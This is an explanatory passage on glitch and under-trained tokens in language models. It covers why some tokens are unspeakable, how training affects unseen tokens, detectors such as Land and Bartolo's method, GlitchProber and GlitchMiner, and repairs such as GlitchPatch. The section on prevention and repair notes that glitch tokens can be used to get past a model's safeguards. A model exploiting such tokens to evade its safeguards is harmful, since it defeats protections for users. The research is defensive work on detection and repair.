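Grivas and colleagues also tested 143 translation models and found unspeakable tokens in 13 of them, all from a set of 32 models released by the Helsinki NLP group. An Arabic-to-English model had the most, with 184. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled strings. Only two were word stems, "erecti" and the beginning of the Russian word for "preliminary". The researchers did not expect losing these tokens to affect translation quality.

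For 10,000 output vectors with random entries, Grivas and colleagues expect no unspeakable tokens above about 30 dimensions. The Helsinki models have 512 dimensions and still have some, so dimension alone does not explain these cases. Training can produce arrangements of vectors that are unlikely by chance. Rare tokens were the most likely to be unspeakable or difficult to rule out as unspeakable.

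Later checks have mostly agreed. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more language models and found no unspeakable words. Pappalardo examined how quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, affects the output vectors by rounding them. GPT-2 small loses no further tokens at 8 or 4 bits. With one form of 3-bit rounding it loses 175, including 70 numbers, because their vectors become identical to those of other tokens. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B has no unspeakable tokens before rounding.

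But some language models do have unspeakable tokens at full precision. Pappalardo found 2,233 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 2,212 of them have exactly the same output vector as another token. Those 2,212 are unspeakable because each always gets the same score as its duplicate, so it can at best tie for the highest score. This is a simpler failure than the one MadHatter proposed for GPT-2.

### Random directions in GPT-J

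Another LessWrong user proved the same hull result, then used a different method to test whether glitch tokens lie inside the hull. The user drew 3 million random directions and recorded which of GPT-J's token vectors scored highest along each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never scored highest. These included 85 of the 133 anomalous tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had listed, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". As a control, the user repeated the experiment with random vectors in place of GPT-J's, and every one of them scored highest at least 16 times.

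The control shows that the 510 tokens are unusual, but not that they are unspeakable. If a token never wins in 3 million draws, the directions in which it wins probably make up less than about a millionth of the total. That can still be a wide region, because GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, and in that many dimensions almost all random directions are nearly at right angles to any given vector. The directions within 45 degrees of a given vector make up less than one part in 10⁶⁰⁰ of the total, so random draws would never find them. The output directions of a network trained to produce a particular token are not random, so they could still fall in such a region.

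Rumbelow and Watkins found that most anomalous tokens in GPT-J are close to the centroid, which offers another explanation. Subtracting the centroid from every embedding doesn't change how the tokens rank. After this subtraction, when *h* is random, the scores of most anomalous tokens vary only about a seventeenth as much as a typical token's. These tokens would almost never rank first, whether inside the hull or just outside it.

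Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 also never came first. GPT-J writes such characters all the time, so it is hard to believe that most of them are unspeakable. The results are more conclusive for the other 48 anomalous tokens. Each came first at least once, which proves that its vector is not inside the hull.

The experiment may well have used the wrong vectors, too. The user described them as token embeddings and assumed that GPT-J has tied weights like GPT-2, but GPT-J's weights are untied. If the vectors came from the input side, the wins and losses don't show which tokens GPT-J can choose.

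## Under-trained tokens: what training does to them and how they are detected

GPT-2 uses one vector per token for both input and output, while GPT-J uses a separate vector for each. This matters most for a token that never occurs in the training text, because training affects input and output vectors very differently.

### What training does to an unseen token

During training, a model predicts the next token at every position in a text. The loss at each position is −log *pₜ*, where *t* is the token that actually comes next. Gradient descent then adjusts all the output vectors a little. The vector of *t* moves towards the final activation *h*, and every other vector moves away from it:

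*wᵢ* ← *wᵢ* − *η pᵢ h*,

where *η* is a small step size and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to token *i*. An unseen token is never the right answer, so its output vector only ever moves away.

If *h* alternates between (3, 1) and (3, −1), the pushes on the second entry of *wᵢ* roughly cancel, but those on the first add up and make it increasingly negative. Token *i* then gets a negative score at both activations. All unseen tokens receive much the same pushes, so Land and Bartolo expect the output vectors of these tokens to end up pointing in a similar direction, away from the model's average final activation. They suggest that the model can learn to keep a constant component in *h* that gives all these tokens very low logits in every context.

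A separate input embedding gets no such pushes. The model looks up a row only when the token occurs in the text, so the gradient never changes the row of an unseen token. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the row moves towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its starting value, which is usually small. Weight decay may be why most of GPT-J's anomalous tokens lie at nearly the same distance from the centroid, since embeddings that have all shrunk almost to zero are close together.

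Neel Nanda pointed out in a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post that tied weights make GPT-2 a special case. The row of an unseen token in GPT-2 gets a strong training signal from the output side and none from the input side. Its odd position in the embedding space therefore comes entirely from GPT-2 learning not to write the token. Nanda had heard from someone who worked on GPT-3 that it has separate input and output matrices, so doubted that the clustering in GPT-2 would carry over. Nanda thought GPT-3 failed because it had learned that these tokens never come up, and its copying mechanisms had never needed to work on them.

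The shared push can explain why the anomalous tokens cluster together in GPT-2, but not why the cluster is nearest to the centroid in GPT2-small and farthest from it in GPT2-xl.

### How to detect under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned these two effects into a detector. For a model with tied weights, they start with a set *R* of tokens that the model almost certainly never saw, such as unused placeholders or bytes that do not occur in UTF-8. They average the output vectors of these tokens,

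*u* = (1/|*R*|) Σ *wᵢ*, summed over the tokens *i* in *R*,

and then calculate how far each token's output vector points away from this average:

*dᵢ* = 1 − (*wᵢ* · *u*) / (|*wᵢ*| |*u*|).

This is the cosine distance. It is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

For a model with untied weights, the detection method measures the length of each input embedding and flags the shortest as suspect. This needs no reference set, but it depends on how the developers applied weight decay. In Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, weight decay affects only the weights in use at each step, so the embeddings of unseen tokens do not shrink to zero, though they are still short enough to stand out. The first version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for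 AI, had no weight decay, so it requires a measure based on the output vectors.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test each one with three prompts that make repetition very likely. In one prompt, a device repeats the token about twenty times, and the model has to repeat it once more. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and they record the tested token's highest probability at any point. They count the token as confirmed under-trained if this probability is below 1%.

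Land and Bartolo validated the method on OLMo v1.7, for which they had counts of how often each token occurred in training. The measures correlated strongly with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Using the prompts, they confirmed 175 of the 993 candidates. When they ran the same prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, they confirmed only 191, so checking 2% of the vocabulary was enough to find about 92% of the confirmed tokens.

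The prompts can still misclassify tokens. If a model translates foreign words into English instead of repeating them, even a well-trained foreign word may get a very low probability. A token may also pass after twenty repetitions and still cause errors in an ordinary prompt.

### Matched and mismatched vocabularies

Land and Bartolo's results include two vocabularies that are each shared by several models, so they allow a comparison between models trained on text similar to the tokenizer's and models trained on other text. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 reuse GPT-2's vocabulary. GPT-NeoX and Pythia share a vocabulary that EleutherAI built from the Pile, the dataset it also used to train those models. OLMo later reused that vocabulary with different training data.

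| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2's own | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | Reused from GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its training data | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | Built from its training data | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 175 of 993 |

In both cases, the models that reuse a vocabulary have more under-trained tokens than the models it was made for, with more than ten times as many for the GPT-NeoX vocabulary. The models also differ in size and amount of training data, so mismatched text may not be the only reason, but it is hard to see why those differences would produce the same pattern twice. Even with its own vocabulary, GPT-2 has several times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as Pythia. This fits Rumbelow and Watkins's suspicion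 that OpenAI built the vocabulary from broader text than it used for training.

Phi-2 and GPT-J fail the test on " SolidGoldMagikarp", but GPT-2 passes. GPT-2 may have been trained on a few mentions of the name in WebText. Tied weights could be another reason, though Land and Bartolo did not test this. With tied weights, a token's embedding is also its output vector, so if GPT-2's layers copy the embedding forward with little change, the token's score rises even if the model was never trained to write it. This shortcut would fail for a hard-to-speak token, because another token scores higher along its direction. GPT-J can't use the shortcut because its weights are untied.

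Shared vocabularies also help find glitch tokens in models whose weights are secret. Several open models use extended or modified versions of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizer and have under-trained tokens such as "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative". Land and Bartolo put such strings in a Python list of "passwords" and asked OpenAI's models to reformat the list without changing anything. All the models older than GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong.

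### Detectors that use clusters, activations and uncertainty

Other researchers define glitch tokens by what the model does with them. Testing every token is the simplest way to find them, but it is slow for a large vocabulary, so most later tools try to reduce the number of tests.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced GlitchHunter, which searches for glitch tokens using their tendency to cluster in the embedding space. It links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph, picks out suspicious clusters and repeats the process on those. In its developers' tests on eight models, it took 80% less time than an exhaustive search. Its precision (the share of flagged tokens that were glitch tokens) reached 99.44%, but its recall (the share of all glitch tokens that it found) averaged 63.20%.

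*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared how Llama 2 processes glitch tokens and normal tokens. The differences in attention and in the feed-forward parts of the layers were largest from about the 19th of 32 layers onwards, so the paper's detection method uses activations from those later layers. The method asks the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary, then trains a classifier to recognise the failures from these activations. It applies the classifier to the remaining tokens and runs the repetition test on those it flags.

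On five models, GlitchProber took 89 minutes on average, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter and 1,610 for an exhaustive search. Its average recall was 64.47%, while GlitchHunter's was 26.52%, far below the figure its developers had reported. Both tools had a precision of 100%. GlitchProber's procedure guarantees this, because it reports only tokens that fail the repetition test, and failing that test is what defines a glitch token.

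*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches for tokens that make the model uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The tool uses the gradient of the entropy to choose which nearby tokens in the embedding space to test next. In Wu and colleagues' tests on ten models from five families, it was more accurate than earlier tools and needed fewer queries. However, it could miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence, as ChatGPT may have done when it consistently answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

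*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) takes a fourth approach, which needs no prompts. It analyses the main directions in a model's output matrix and suggests this analysis as a complement to the other detectors. It attributes glitch tokens to too few occurrences in the training text. It also finds clusters of objectionable words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which it attributes to those words occurring too often.

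### Why the counts for Llama 2 differ so much

Zhang and colleagues labelled 6,425 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens as glitch tokens, about one in five. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) counted 4,743.

| Count | Tokens tested | A token counts if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | 639 | its probability stays below 1% on three highly repetitive prompts | 20 |
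| Fan and colleagues | 31,771 | the model fails to repeat it once, after a prompt that begins the answer | 4,743 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32,000 | the model fails to repeat it once | 6,425 |

Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of the vocabulary, but this probably explains little of the gap, since testing all the other tokens in OLMo added only 16. The different standards for failure matter much more. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%, it writes the wrong token at temperature 0, so the correct token fails Zhang and colleagues' test. The same token passes Land and Bartolo's test because 30% is far above their threshold. Land and Bartolo's prompts also contain many copies of the token, which makes it easier to repeat. Zhang and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 2, which can fail in additional ways, such as commenting on a string instead of returning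 it.

The exact wording of the prompt also affects the results. Fan and colleagues asked almost the same question as Zhang and colleagues, but ended the prompt with the words "Here is the repeated string:". They also left out 229 tokens, mostly ones that the tokenizer never produces from text. Leaving these out explains at most 229 of the 1,682 tokens by which the two failure counts differ. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the prompt.

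The larger numbers mostly measure how reliably Llama 2 follows one request. Under-trained tokens account for a small part of the failures, so the numbers do not mean that thousands of the model's tokens were missing from its training data.

### Glitch tokens in models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models still have glitch tokens. Willison described examples from DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Fan and colleagues give several from DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version of V3 with 685 billion parameters. When asked to repeat "ennettuna", the model wrote "abcabcabcabc", and it gave the length of "Kapunoang" as 3. When asked to spell "ispiele", it answered "e-x-i-m-p-l-e". That token is the end of "Beispiele", the German word for "examples", so its embedding seems to carry the rough meaning but not enough information to spell it.

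Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent count in *GlitchPatch*, testing every token in ten open models. They used GlitchQuiz, a test from their earlier paper *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), to ask each model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed repetition | Failed repetition or spelling | Failed any task |
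|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 13,488 | 15,878 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 12,204 | 17,026 | 20,444 |

Adding the spelling and counting tasks increases the totals by more than half in each of these models. Tang and colleagues argue that counting failures are specific to certain tokens, because the models count correctly for at least 80% of the vocabulary. But long or unusual strings are probably harder to count even if the model saw them often, so a counting failure does not mean that a token is under-trained. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, yet the larger one fails on 28% fewer tokens, so the number of failing tokens also depends on the model's general ability.

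Tang and colleagues also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. However, when Fan and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral's 7B model with their single repetition prompt, they counted 2,539 glitch tokens in the earlier version and 1,020 in the later one. They attribute the drop to larger and more varied training data, but did not test this explanation.

### Prevention and repair

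Glitch tokens can cause harmful outputs or help users bypass a model's safeguards, so developers have a security reason to filter them from inputs or repair the vocabulary.

The most direct way to prevent under-trained tokens is to build the tokenizer from text that resembles the training data. Land and Bartolo also recommend processing text the same way at every stage and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the full training run begins. They suggest limiting how much a single document can contribute to the merge counts. In StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, they traced several long under-trained tokens to one document that repeated a very long variable name.

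Tokenizer design can also reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two tokenizers that share the first 90% of their vocabulary. One fills the rest with more pieces of words, as ordinary byte-pair encoding does, and the other with sequences of several words. The researchers trained a small Llama model with each tokenizer, added dummy tokens that never occurred in the training text, and followed Land and Bartolo's method to look for tokens with embeddings similar to those of the dummies. The tokenizer with multi-word tokens had far fewer. Ordinary byte-pair encoding seems to run out of useful word pieces towards the end of a large vocabulary.

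One way to repair an existing model is to change how it processes glitch tokens. GlitchProber can adjust unusual activations towards their normal range, which repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner adds a small set of trained weights that become active only when a prompt contains a known glitch token. It repaired 86.88%, but they tested it on the same tokens and prompts they had trained it on.

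GlitchPatch changes the model's input rather than the model. Deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens does not work well, because the tokenizer also uses them to build other tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also prevents the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", a normal token. Tang and colleagues found that deleting all such rules in this model raised the share of glitch tokens from 11.86% to 12.74%. GlitchPatch therefore keeps the rules and replaces only the glitch token with shorter tokens that spell the same string. For each glitch token, it tests up to eight replacements in advance and keeps the best one if it passes further checks.

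This repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 70.73% for GlitchCleaner and 24.63% for GlitchProber in the same tests. Both older tools did much worse here than in their developers' own evaluations. GlitchHunter had shown a similar drop in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The models and tests differed each time, so repair rates from different papers are not comparable.

GlitchPatch changes neither the layers nor the output vectors, so its success suggests that many of these failures begin with the input. But splitting the token also lets the model copy the string piece by piece. The repetition test checks only the resulting text, so a repaired model can pass without outputting the original token.
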